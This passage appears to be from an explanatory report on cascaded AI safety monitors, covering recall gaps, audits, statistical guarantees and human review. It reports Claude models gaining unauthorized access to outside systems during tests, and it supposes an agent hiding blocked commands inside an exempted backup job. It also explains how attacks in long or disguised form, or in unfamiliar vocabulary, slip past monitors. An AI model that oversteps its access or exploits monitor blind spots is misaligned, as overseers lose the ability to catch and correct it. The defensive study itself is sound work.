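| Very long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
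| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised by another language model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The training data for both probes included short attacks and attacks spread over several turns, but none of the other three kinds. If Kramár and colleagues had tested the linear probe only on short prompts, they would have measured a recall of 86% and not discovered that it was below 1% on very long ones. Their preferred probe handles long prompts well but misses more than two fifths of the disguised attacks. They set the thresholds mainly to avoid false alarms, so a first check that escalates more freely would miss fewer attacks of every kind, though it could still miss kinds of attack that weren't in the test.

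If one kind of violation makes up a share r of all violations, the chance that N random violations include none of that kind is (1 − r)^N. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, applies this formula to programs that language models write to simulate a physical system. A developer accepts such a program if it reproduces a sample of the system's behaviour. When the test examples are independent of the training examples, the chance that both sets miss a kind is (1 − r) raised to the power of their combined size. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on 1,000 violations and tests it on 1,000 others. A kind that makes up one violation in 1,000 has a 13.5% chance of being absent from both sets. If there are 20 such kinds, between two and three of them will be absent on average, and the measured recall will not cover them.

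### Errors made with confidence

Many cascades escalate only cases where the first check is uncertain. This works if the first check tends to be uncertain when it is wrong, but on unfamiliar inputs it is often confident even when it is wrong.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested classifiers that need very little compute and score a prompt by the words and characters it contains. They trained the classifiers on four public collections of jailbreaks and tested them on five others, whose attacks were phrased and structured differently. The classifiers labelled 72% of the new attacks as harmless with high confidence, so those attacks never reached the next stage, a small neural network.

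Words that don't occur in the training data get almost no weight in such a classifier. An attack in new vocabulary therefore gives it little evidence of harm and gets a low score instead of a middling one. Majhi and colleagues argue that adjusting the threshold isn't enough to fix this. In their experiment, sending 20% of the unfamiliar prompts to the neural network raised the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.435 to 0.573. Since 97% of the test prompts were attacks, this implies that recall rose from roughly 28% to 40%. On familiar kinds of prompt, the first stage settled 80% of cases with almost no loss of accuracy, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

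*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a cascade that could send the 20% most uncertain cases, or about 26 in each batch of 128, to a larger model. In one, a user asks how to damage someone's car, and the chatbot gives advice on puncturing the tires. The probe was confident that this was low-stakes, so the conversation ranked only 100th in its batch for uncertainty and never reached the larger model, which would have judged it correctly. In the other, a routine report on a wrist scan ranked 24th and went to the larger model, which overruled the probe's correct judgment that it was low-stakes.

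### When both checks miss the same cases

The figure of 85.5 assumes the second check does equally well on violations the first check caught and on those it missed. If the operator instead runs both checks on all 100 violations, the first misses 5 and the second misses 10, but the two sets of misses may overlap to any degree.

| Overlap between the misses | Caught by the cascade | Of the 5 never escalated, the second check would have caught |
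|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 5 |
| As much as chance would give | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| Complete | 90 | 0 |

Overlap between the two checks' misses makes the cascade look slightly better, because the second check would have caught fewer of the violations that the first one misses. But it also makes the remaining misses harder to discover. If the overlap is complete, running the second check on all the traffic would catch nothing more, and an operator who used it to look for missed violations would conclude that there were none.

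How much the checks' errors overlap depends on how similar the checks are. Majhi and colleagues found that the errors of a word-based classifier and their neural network overlapped by only 23% on familiar prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's probe and its Haiku classifier tend to make different mistakes. In Kramár and colleagues' results, however, disguised attacks are the hardest kind for both the preferred probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some violations are probably hard for any check that reads the same text.

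Even where the two checks do differ, a cascade benefits from the difference only on escalated cases.

### Users and models that adapt

A recall figure is an average over some mixture of violations, and the people or models committing them can change that mixture. Suppose 95% of attacks are short and 5% are very long. Given the miss rates above, the simple linear probe would have an overall recall of about 82%. If attackers noticed that very long prompts get through and switched to them entirely, the same probe's recall would fall to 0.9%. A sound check doesn't have this weakness, because its guarantee covers every run, including those an attacker would choose.

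Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe closes that gap, but they say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. An operator can fix each weakness as it becomes known, but the measured recall will be out of date again when attackers find the next one.

Adaptation doesn't require any intent to deceive. One of Aguilar Martín's simulated systems is a cart on a track with a wall. A program that omits the wall can pass the acceptance test, because carts that move at random seldom reach the wall. A planner then uses the program to choose the cart's actions. The planner searches only for the largest reward, which lies beyond the wall. Because the program treats the route there as open, the planner drives the cart into the wall in every episode. In this experiment, only about 2% of the planner's queries to the program fell in the region where the test could be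 shown to detect an error of this size.

An AI model could be in a similar position if its training rewarded results that a monitor didn't flag. The training would favour whatever the monitor missed, whether or not the model had any notion of being monitored. A monitor's recall can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

### Certificates that don't survive a cascade

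For some classifiers, we can prove a limited guarantee, usually that small changes to a given input, up to a stated size, won't change the classifier's answer. Mangal and colleagues showed in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) that a cascade of classifiers certified in this way may not have the guarantee itself, even when every individual certificate is correct.

Some cascades use the answer of the first classifier that can certify its own answer, meaning it can prove that it would give the same answer on every nearby input. Suppose classifier A can't certify its answer on some input, so the cascade turns to classifier B, which answers "harmful" and certifies that answer. On a nearby input, A may be able to certify the answer "harmless", and the cascade then uses A's answer without consulting B. B's certificate is still true, but it applies only to B, so it doesn't guarantee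 that the cascade gives the same answer on every nearby input.

In model checking, stacking sound abstractions produces another sound abstraction. No similar result holds for monitors, so any guarantee has to cover the whole cascade, including the rule for when to escalate.

### A statistical guarantee in place of a proof

Statistics can provide a guarantee for a whole cascade, though a weaker one than soundness. Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, selects settings whose long-run error rate is below a chosen limit, with a known chance of being wrong. Let λ be a setting of the cascade, such as its escalation threshold, and let R(λ) be the long-run rate of some unwanted outcome at that setting. The operator chooses a limit α for this rate and a tolerated chance of failure δ. The method returns a set of approved settings, Λ*, such that

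Pr(R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in Λ*) ≥ 1 − δ.

There is at least a 1 − δ chance that every approved setting keeps the rate at or below α. This probability is over the random draw of the labelled cases that the operator set aside for the test.

The method tests the assumption that a setting is bad, meaning that its true rate is above α. It approves the setting only if the results would have a probability of at most δ under that assumption. When an operator tries many settings, a bad one may pass by luck. Fixing the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first setting that fails keeps the chance of approving any bad setting at or below δ, however many settings are on the list.

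Suppose the operator wants an error rate of at most 20%, accepts a 10% chance of failure and has 555 labelled cases. A true error rate of 20% would give 111 errors on average. The method approves a setting only if it makes at most 98 errors (17.7%). The gap between 17.7% and 20% allows for luck, and it shrinks as the number of labelled cases grows.

Pona and colleagues built Calibrate-Then-Delegate on this method. Their cascade has a safety probe, a larger language model that they call the expert, and a second probe that decides when to consult the expert. This second probe predicts how much the expert would improve the answer. For a case x whose correct label is y, the improvement is

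v = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x),

the probability that the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability that the safety probe gives to it. For the question about damaging a car, v was about +1.00, because the probe was confidently wrong and the expert confidently right. For the wrist scan it was −0.95. Nobody knows the correct label of a live case, so Pona and colleagues trained the second probe to estimate v from the monitored model's activations, using cases with known labels. The cascade consults the expert whenever the estimate is above a threshold, which Learn-then-Test sets.

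The operator can use the guarantee to limit the share of cases that go to the expert, and the method then looks for the most accurate setting within that limit. The operator can instead require a minimum accuracy, and the method looks for the setting that meets it with the fewest expert calls. The cascade can always stay within the limit by never calling the expert, but it may be unable to reach the required accuracy, in which case the method approves nothing.

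Pona and colleagues tested the design on four datasets from McKenzie and colleagues' work on high-stakes interactions: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, and exchanges in which a model uses tools. They compared it with McKenzie and colleagues' rule, which uses the probe's uncertainty to choose a fixed share of each batch to send to the expert. They used a strong expert, Gemma 3 27B, and a weak one, Llama 3.2 1B, which was often less accurate than the probe.

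With the strong expert and a 35% budget, the new design scored 4.0 points higher on AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes case gets a higher score than a random low-stakes one. Its accuracy was 2.8 points higher, and it also did better with the weak expert. Most of the gain came from choosing better cases to escalate. When Pona and colleagues kept the fixed share but ranked cases by estimated improvement instead of uncertainty, AUROC rose 3.8 points.

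With the strong expert, however, the rank correlation between the second probe's estimates and the true improvement was only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The second probe also reads the same activations as the safety probe, so both can miss a violation that leaves no trace there resembling the training examples.

The guarantee held in the tests. Pona and colleagues required an accuracy of at least 80%, allowing a 10% chance of failure, and repeated the whole procedure on 500 random splits of their data.

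| Result over 500 splits | With Learn-then-Test | Accepting any setting with at most 20% observed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy fell below 80% on new cases | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| The method approved some setting | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of cases sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |

Choosing a threshold because it met the target on a test set is risky. In this comparison, that approach failed more than 40% of the time. The method that avoided these failures consulted the expert more than twice as often, and in a third of the trials it couldn't approve any setting.

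### What the guarantee covers when violations are rare

Learn-then-Test assumes that the labelled cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. The 500 splits satisfied this because each divided one pool of data at random. Live traffic satisfies it only while users keep behaving as they did when the operator collected the labelled cases. An attacker who learns what passes and repeats it violates both parts of the assumption, because the attempts depend on one another and the distribution shifts.

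The choice of error rate matters just as much. Half the cases in Pona and colleagues' datasets are high-stakes, so a check that passed everything would be wrong half the time. But if only one exchange in 10,000 is a violation, the same check would have an overall error rate of 0.01%. It would meet a limit of 20%, or even 0.1%, without catching any violations.

An operator can limit the share of violations that the first check misses by testing the check on violations alone. This test needs few examples. If the check catches all of 59 randomly chosen violations, the operator can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 95%, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. To show a recall of at least 99% with the same confidence, the check must catch all of 299.

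Finding those violations is the hard part. At a base rate of one in 10,000, someone would have to label about 590,000 random exchanges to collect 59. The operator already has violations from past escalations, but the first check flagged every one of them, so measuring recall on them would give 100% whatever the true figure was. Red-teamers or language models can produce more, but the guarantee then extends to real violations only if the produced ones resemble them in the ways that affect whether the check flags them.

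### Auditing the traffic that passed

The remaining option is to audit a random sample of passed traffic, the exchanges that the first check didn't escalate. If a share m of passed traffic consists of violations, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives m ≈ 3/n. So if n audits find no violations, the operator can be 95% confident that violations make up no more than about 3/n of passed traffic.

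To establish a limit of one in 100,000, the operator needs to do about 300,000 audits without finding a violation. This is six times the 50,000 exchanges that the first check escalates in a day. If each audit uses as many units as a run of the second check, the audits use 300,000 units, compared with 60,000 for a day's monitoring. At two minutes per exchange, human auditors would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

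One in 100,000 passed exchanges is 9.5 a day, so with 100 violations a day in total, the operator could still show a recall of only about 90%. To show 99%, the operator would need around 2.85 million clean audits, which is as many exchanges as pass the first check in three days.

The audits may also find violations. In the example, the first check actually misses 5 violations a day, so a sample of 300,000 exchanges spread over a month would contain 1.6 of them on average and have only about a one-in-five chance of containing none. Finding one raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly one in 63,000, but it also gives the developer a useful example of a violation the first check can't detect.

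Spreading the audits over a month makes them practical. At 10,000 a day, they raise the daily total from 60,000 units to 70,000. The limit then applies to the month as a whole, and a new attack that works for one day could easily be missing from the sample.

All these figures assume that the auditor recognizes every violation it examines. If it recognizes only a fraction a of the violations that the first check missed, the limit becomes 3/(a × n). With a at 90%, this makes little difference. With a at 10%, 300,000 clean audits establish a limit of only one in 10,000, which is the base rate in all traffic, so they provide no evidence that the first check catches anything. Overlapping misses matter most here. An operator who uses the second check as the auditor needs to know a, which ordinary test results don't include. Having people examine part of the sample, or using a model that works from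 different information, would help.

### Looking where violations are likeliest

Nearly all randomly audited exchanges are ones that the first check scored as clearly harmless. The operator could instead concentrate audits on passed exchanges that scored close to the threshold. Suppose 4 of the 5 missed violations are among the 5% of passed traffic with the highest scores, which is 47,500 exchanges. Then 30,000 audits in that group would find 2.5 violations on average. The same number of audits spread randomly over all passed traffic would find 0.16, about a sixteenth as many.

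Auditing near misses depends on the first check's scores still being informative below the threshold. In Majhi and colleagues' test on unfamiliar attacks, the scores were not informative there, and most of the missed violations had confidently harmless scores. An operator who audited only the near misses would find none of those violations and might conclude that the first check was working well.

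A safer method gives every passed exchange some chance of selection and weights each violation found by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the operator audits 20,000 of the 47,500 suspicious exchanges and 10,000 of the other 902,500. Each violation found in the first group then counts as about 2.4 violations, and each one found in the second counts as about 90. The estimated total is right on average even if the scores are worthless, though poor scores make it less precise.

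But weighting can't replace evidence that the operator didn't collect. If 10,000 audits in the low-scoring group find nothing, the 95% upper limit on that group's violation rate is 3 in 10,000, or about 270 violations, which is more than the service has in all its traffic. Sampling by suspicion can therefore find misses to learn from with relatively few audits, but showing that there are few confident misses requires many audits of the exchanges that look safest.

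### When nobody checked the right records

Some misses happen before any check assigns a score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

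Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed internet access was possible. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI risks. The fourth incident was in the missed set, so the scan couldn't have found it, however accurate it was.

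Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to the second, where Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This first stage is closer to an over-approximation than a probe is. A model can't break into an outside system over the internet without internet access, so a filter that catches every sign of access will catch every such break-in, along with much harmless activity. The remaining risk is that a transcript might not record the access in a form the filter recognizes. The search found all four known incidents, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't miss others, because a method with 47% recall would find all four about 5% of the time. The incidents also resembled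 one another, since they all came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search.

METR later reviewed Anthropic's broader argument about the risk from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely, partly because the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage. But it considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had unknown and pervasive misalignment. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use.

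In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

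Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review. Even so, people who saw more of the evidence than the public did came away with less confidence in the monitoring, so outsiders should be cautious about inferring a low miss rate from published results alone.

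## Deciding whether an alarm is real

CEGAR checks whether each alarm is real by replaying it on the real system, and the replay always gives the right answer. AI oversight has no test that works for every alarm, so the checks an operator can use depend on what the agent is suspected of. It is much easier to establish that an agent deleted a file than that it meant to do harm.

### What re-runs and logs can settle

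Suppose a monitor flags a command because it might delete files outside the agent's project. The operator can run the command in a sandbox with a copy of the files and see which ones it deletes, which is the closest thing to CEGAR's replay. If the command deletes something it shouldn't, the alarm is almost certainly real. If it doesn't, the alarm may still be real, because the sandbox is itself a simplified copy. For example, a script that deletes files more than 30 days old will delete nothing if copying the files gave them new dates.

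Re-running the agent is less conclusive than re-running its command. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the agent may do something else the second time. Twenty re-runs can show roughly how often the situation leads to the flagged action, but not whether the agent took that action originally.

To decide whether an alarm is real, the operator needs logs. If an agent reports that all its tests passed and the log shows that it never ran them, the report is false. Checking a log is easier than model checking in one respect, because the operator examines only one run instead of every possible run. But it works only if the agent can't edit the log and the log covers the relevant events. Otherwise, a missing entry could mean either that the event didn't happen or that it wasn't recorded.

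### Why intent has no replay test

A log shows what an agent did, but it may fit several explanations of why. Transcripts show that, in the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during tests whose instructions described a simulation. But the transcripts aren't enough to determine whether the models would have done the same to systems they believed were real.

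Researchers could re-run such a test with accurate instructions. If the model then refrained, the false instructions probably mattered. But this would be evidence of how the model tends to behave under conditions the researchers chose, and the model might think the re-run was another simulation. CEGAR's replay works because the property is either true or false in every state of the system, whereas a log doesn't record a model's purpose.

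An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by rewriting the rule. "The agent must not go against the user's wishes" requires someone to judge what the user wished. "The agent must not delete a branch on a shared server unless the user named that branch" can be checked against the log. The second rule is narrower, so it misses other ways of overstepping, and it also flags some deletions the user would have welcomed. Where no such rule is good enough, a model or a person has to judge.

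### Language models that sort program warnings

The nearest tested equivalent comes from software verification itself. Static analysers produce many false alarms, and researchers have tried using language models to separate these from real bugs. A reported bug either can occur or can't, so researchers can count a model's mistakes.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) tested this on 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software. Developers and reviewers there had already found that 105 were real and 328 were false. With a plain prompt, four language models removed only 26–52% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 16–38% of the real bugs.

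The best method first used static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program could reach the reported bug. A language model then judged whether those conditions could all hold. The method removed 94–98% of the false alarms but also dismissed 12–25% of the real bugs. It would save a lot of work, since a person needs 10 to 20 minutes to review each alarm. But Tencent is more cautious about dismissing alarms, and has a second person check any that the first reviewer calls false.

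*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one. One run that triggers the bug is enough to confirm it, but a dismissal has to rule out every such run. The paper gives the example of a bug in an Android audio driver that an earlier language-model filter and human reviewers had both missed. The driver rejects any number above 16, then uses the number to control how far it writes into a 16-element array. This check lets through some unsafe negative values, because the number is a signed 64-bit integer that the driver later cuts down to 32 bits. The value −(2^32 − 17) passes the check and then becomes 17, so the driver writes past the end of the array.

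In Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, a language model writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up the part of the driver the warning concerns. A static analyser called Eva, rather than the model, then checks whether the error can occur in the harness for any value the inputs could take. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva rules the error out and the harness passes three checks: the inputs keep their full range, the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and it follows the route that the original warning described. Otherwise, the warning stays open for a person to inspect.

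The evaluation of EVIDENT used 200 warnings from Android drivers, of which 40 were real. It compared EVIDENT with BugLens, an earlier filter, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the full source code. All the results below use GPT-5.5.

| Method | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs lost, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex decides | 124 | 18 |
| Codex decides, with instructions to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
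| BugLens decides | 127 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 decides after seeing EVIDENT's analysis | 98 | 4 |
| EVIDENT (Eva decides) | 102 | 0 |

In the fourth row, GPT-5.5 had the analyser's results, and letting it overrule them lost four real bugs without removing any more false alarms. In three of the four cases, it made a mistake about how C handles integers.

The harness also needs checks against the model's assumptions. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.5 choose the input values and dropped the three checks, the system removed 116 false alarms but lost nine real bugs. In eight of those cases, the model had made the range of inputs too narrow. A sandbox can likewise miss a real harm if its builder leaves out the conditions that cause it.

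EVIDENT has lower overall accuracy than BugLens (71.0% against 76.5%), but accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts a lost bug the same as an extra alarm to inspect. EVIDENT kept all 40 real bugs, though that doesn't show it always will. A method that loses 7% of real bugs would still keep all 40 about one time in 18, and the three checks don't prove that the harness preserves every run that matters.

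The same division of labour might help monitors of AI agents. For most of the dangerous actions that Claude Code's auto mode missed, the monitor wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. Anthropic could require the monitor to quote the message in which the user agreed. A simple program could then confirm that the message exists, so the monitor could not rely on an invented one. Someone would still have to judge whether the message covers the action.

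### When the second check is worse than the first

A second check can also make decisions worse by overruling a first check that was right. This happened when Pona and colleagues paired their probe with the weaker of their two experts, which was less accurate than the probe.

Their v, the "delegation value", is how much the probability of the correct label changes when the expert's score replaces the probe's. If the system averages the two scores instead, the change is only v/2. Averaging therefore halves both the damage from a bad second opinion and the benefit of a good one. Two invented cases show the difference, with a cutoff of 0.5 for a correct answer:

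| | Probe | Expert | v | After overwriting | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right, expert wrong | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.40 (wrong) | 0.55 (right) |
| Probe wrong, expert right | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 | 0.70 (right) | 0.45 (wrong) |

With the weak expert, the average value of v was negative on all four of Pona and colleagues' datasets. When the system sent every case to the expert and replaced the probe's scores with the expert's, its performance fell to the expert's own level. Even a perfect ranking of which cases to send first could only delay this fall.

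The expert was still useful for some cases. Pona and colleagues' second probe, which estimates v, found them much better than the older rule of sending the cases where the first probe was least certain. These are the average values of v when the system could send up to 20% of cases:

| Dataset | All cases | Sent by estimated v | Sent by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online harm | −0.15 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
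| Clinical notes | −0.18 | +0.06 | −0.23 |
| Doctor-patient dialogues | −0.29 | +0.11 | −0.05 |
| Tool use | −0.10 | +0.23 | +0.07 |

The result for clinical notes is the least reliable, since the average was negative in one of three training runs. With a 35% budget, overwriting the cases with the highest estimated v was 6.6 percentage points more accurate than choosing cases by uncertainty and averaging. With a larger budget, the new method still stopped at about 35% because further calls didn't improve its results. Averaging kept the older method's accuracy close to the probe's alone, but every call still cost money.

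An operator therefore has to choose a second check by its accuracy on the cases that reach it, rather than by its overall accuracy. In particular, the operator needs to know how often it clears a violation that the first check caught.

### Judges that can decline to answer

A judge does less damage if it can recognize the cases it is likely to get wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a system in which language models judge which of two answers people would prefer, but decline when they aren't confident enough. The operator chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement, α, and a chance of failure, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system then satisfies

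Pr(the judge agrees with people | the judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α.

The method sets the confidence threshold using a few hundred cases that people have already labelled and the same kind of test that Pona and colleagues use for their guarantee. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it for as long as the test allows.

The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure would make the judge decline too often. Language models were overconfident. On one benchmark, GPT-4's confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced this to under 10 points by simulating several annotators. They showed the model a few choices by one person, asked for its verdict, repeated this with other people's choices and averaged the results, so that confidence is low when the simulated annotators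 disagree.

The full system starts with the small model Mistral-7B and moves to GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, whenever the current judge's confidence is too low. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. Jung and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ set to 10%.

| | Summaries, target 90% agreement | Chatbot answers, target 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
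| Cases that received a verdict | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Verdicts that came from GPT-4 | 43.5% | 17.5% |
| Runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Runs that met the target when GPT-4 judged alone and its confidence was taken at face value | 42.0% | 0.1% |

The system met its guarantee in both tests but left 37–44% of cases undecided. On the chatbot answers, the version with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about each case. The version with one simulated annotator cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still gave a verdict on 60.9% of cases.

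People also found the undecided cases harder. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the others. This suggests the judges declined for good reasons, but an operator who passes the undecided cases to people will get less consistent answers.

Agreement with human reviewers, like overall accuracy, is the wrong thing to guarantee in monitoring, because violations are rare. In the running example, a judge that confidently cleared all 50,000 alarms would miss all 95 violations among them and still agree with perfect human reviewers 99.8% of the time.

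### Human reviewers and rare violations

People are worse at finding things that are rare, which makes them less reliable as a last resort. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this in visual search, which Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms, baggage scans and road hazards.

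Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists had at least as much reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

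The effect seems to come mainly from a change in how much evidence people demand. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, and professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Shifts tended to be larger in small studies, so publication bias may exaggerate the average shift.

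Few of these studies used rates below 1%, whereas only 0.19% of the alarms in the running example are real. The closest evidence comes from Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed a very large number of searches for illegal items in a game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These frequencies were for individual items, so the result is most relevant to a rare kind of violation among more common ones.

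Some evidence is more encouraging. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people often miss rare targets because they answer too quickly, and that they miss far fewer when they can correct their answers. All these experiments involve looking at images, which is a different task from reading an agent's transcript. Still, the testers in Anthropic's experiment also became less likely to reject dangerous commands after approving many ordinary ones.

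If people reviewed all 50,000 alarms at two minutes each, the work would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would see a real violation roughly once every two days. If they missed 30% of the violations, as the radiologists did, they would catch 66 or 67 of the 95.

Suppose a model reads the alarms first and passes on 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. People would receive about 585 alarms, of which 15% are real, and could review them in 20 hours. The model would wrongly clear 9.5 violations, which people would never see. People would still catch more violations than before if they missed fewer than 22% of those that reached them. That is plausible, because the radiologists' miss rate fell to 12% when half the cases were positive.

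Other remedies have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and working in pairs. Only interrupting the work with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known positive cases didn't detect more cancers than having two people read every image.

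Inserted cases are still useful for measuring how well reviewers perform. Evans and colleagues suggest using them routinely to audit radiologists. A monitoring team could likewise insert known violations to learn how many its reviewers miss under normal working conditions. Without this check, a reviewer who clears every alarm looks much like a careful one, because nearly all the alarms are false.

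### When the rule is wrong

Some alarms are neither violations nor mistakes by the monitor. For example, BLAST raised an alarm about the Linux driver ll_rw_block.c, which would have released a lock twice if the macro `BUG()` hadn't crashed the system first. Henzinger and colleagues could have added the crash to BLAST's model of the system, but instead they changed the rule so that it no longer applied after a system bug.

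Alarms about AI systems can expose a bad rule in the same way. A monitor might correctly report that an agent sent a customer's address to an outside company, when that company is the courier delivering the customer's order. The alarm is accurate under a rule against sharing personal data, but the rule should have allowed for deliveries. A reviewer who can only choose between "violation" and "false alarm" has no way to report that the rule is wrong. Choosing "violation" blames the agent for doing its job, and choosing "false alarm" implies that the monitor misread what happened.

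The question a reviewer has to answer can be unclear. BugLens normally considers whether a bug would matter for security, but Li and colleagues turned this check off because their labels recorded only whether the error could occur. An error that can occur but doesn't matter for security would be a false alarm with the check on and a real bug with it off. When careful reviewers keep disagreeing about a type of case, the operator should check the wording of the rule before blaming the reviewers.

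Narrowing a rule weakens what a pass guarantees, whereas refinement adds detail to the abstract model and leaves the property unchanged. After Henzinger and colleagues' change, BLAST would no longer report any locking error that followed a system bug, which is safe only if `BUG()` always stops the system. An operator who exempts couriers from a rule on personal data should run the new rule on past violations to check whether it would allow any of them.

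## Changing the first check after a false alarm

After confirming that an alarm was false, CEGAR refines its abstract model to stop the alarm from recurring. To do the same, the operator of an AI monitor can raise a threshold, retrain a classifier or exempt the kind of case that set off the alarm. Each of these changes can make the monitor miss violations it used to catch, which a CEGAR refinement never does.

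### Why a refinement can't hide a violation

The argument takes three lines:

1. If a grouping of states never mixes states that the property distinguishes, the abstract model built from it is an over-approximation.
2. Refinement only splits groups, and splitting a group can't mix states that were separate.
3. The refined model is therefore an over-approximation too, so a pass from it still rules out violations.

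Clarke and colleagues prove the first line for every such grouping, however crude, so the split doesn't have to be sensible. A tool that split groups at random might waste hours and leave the false alarm in place, but it wouldn't hide a violation. If a mistaken replay led the tool to treat a real counterexample as spurious and refine the model, the refined model would still contain a counterpart of the violating run, so the property could never pass.

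A monitor has no such protection. Suppose a false alarm scored 0.24, and the operator raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.25. Every exchange that scores between the two now passes, including any violations. If the reviewer was wrong and the alarm was real, that violation passes too. The new threshold at least affects only exchanges in that range, whereas retraining can raise or lower any score.

### An exemption for the backup job

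Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and a filter escalates every command that touches production credentials (the passwords and keys of the live systems) to a second check. Each night, a backup job reads the database password and copies the database to a storage server. The filter flags the job, the second check finds nothing wrong, and the operator sets the filter to ignore the job from then on.

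Let C be the set of commands that touch production credentials, J the commands that run as part of the backup job, and V the violations. Before the exemption, the filter flags everything in C. Afterwards, it flags only the part of C outside J. The new misses are therefore

C ∩ J ∩ V,

the violations that touch credentials and run as part of the backup job. The exemption is safe only if this set is empty. One harmless run shows only that one member of J isn't a violation. Even 30 harmless nights would be weak evidence, since a job that did something forbidden on one night in ten would produce such a streak about 4% of the time. The exemption may also change what the job is used for. An agent whose other commands keep getting blocked might add one of them to the backup script, simply to finish its task.

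CEGAR has better grounds for its split. In the 12-state example, separating state 9 from states 7 and 8 removed the false alarm only because 9 has no transition into B₄ and none of the three states in B₂ leads to 7 or 8. If even one of those three did, the existential rule would keep the transition from B₂ to the group containing 7 and 8. Both new groups also stay in the model, so a violation that passed through state 9 by another route would still raise an alarm, whereas the filter no longer checks the backup job at all.

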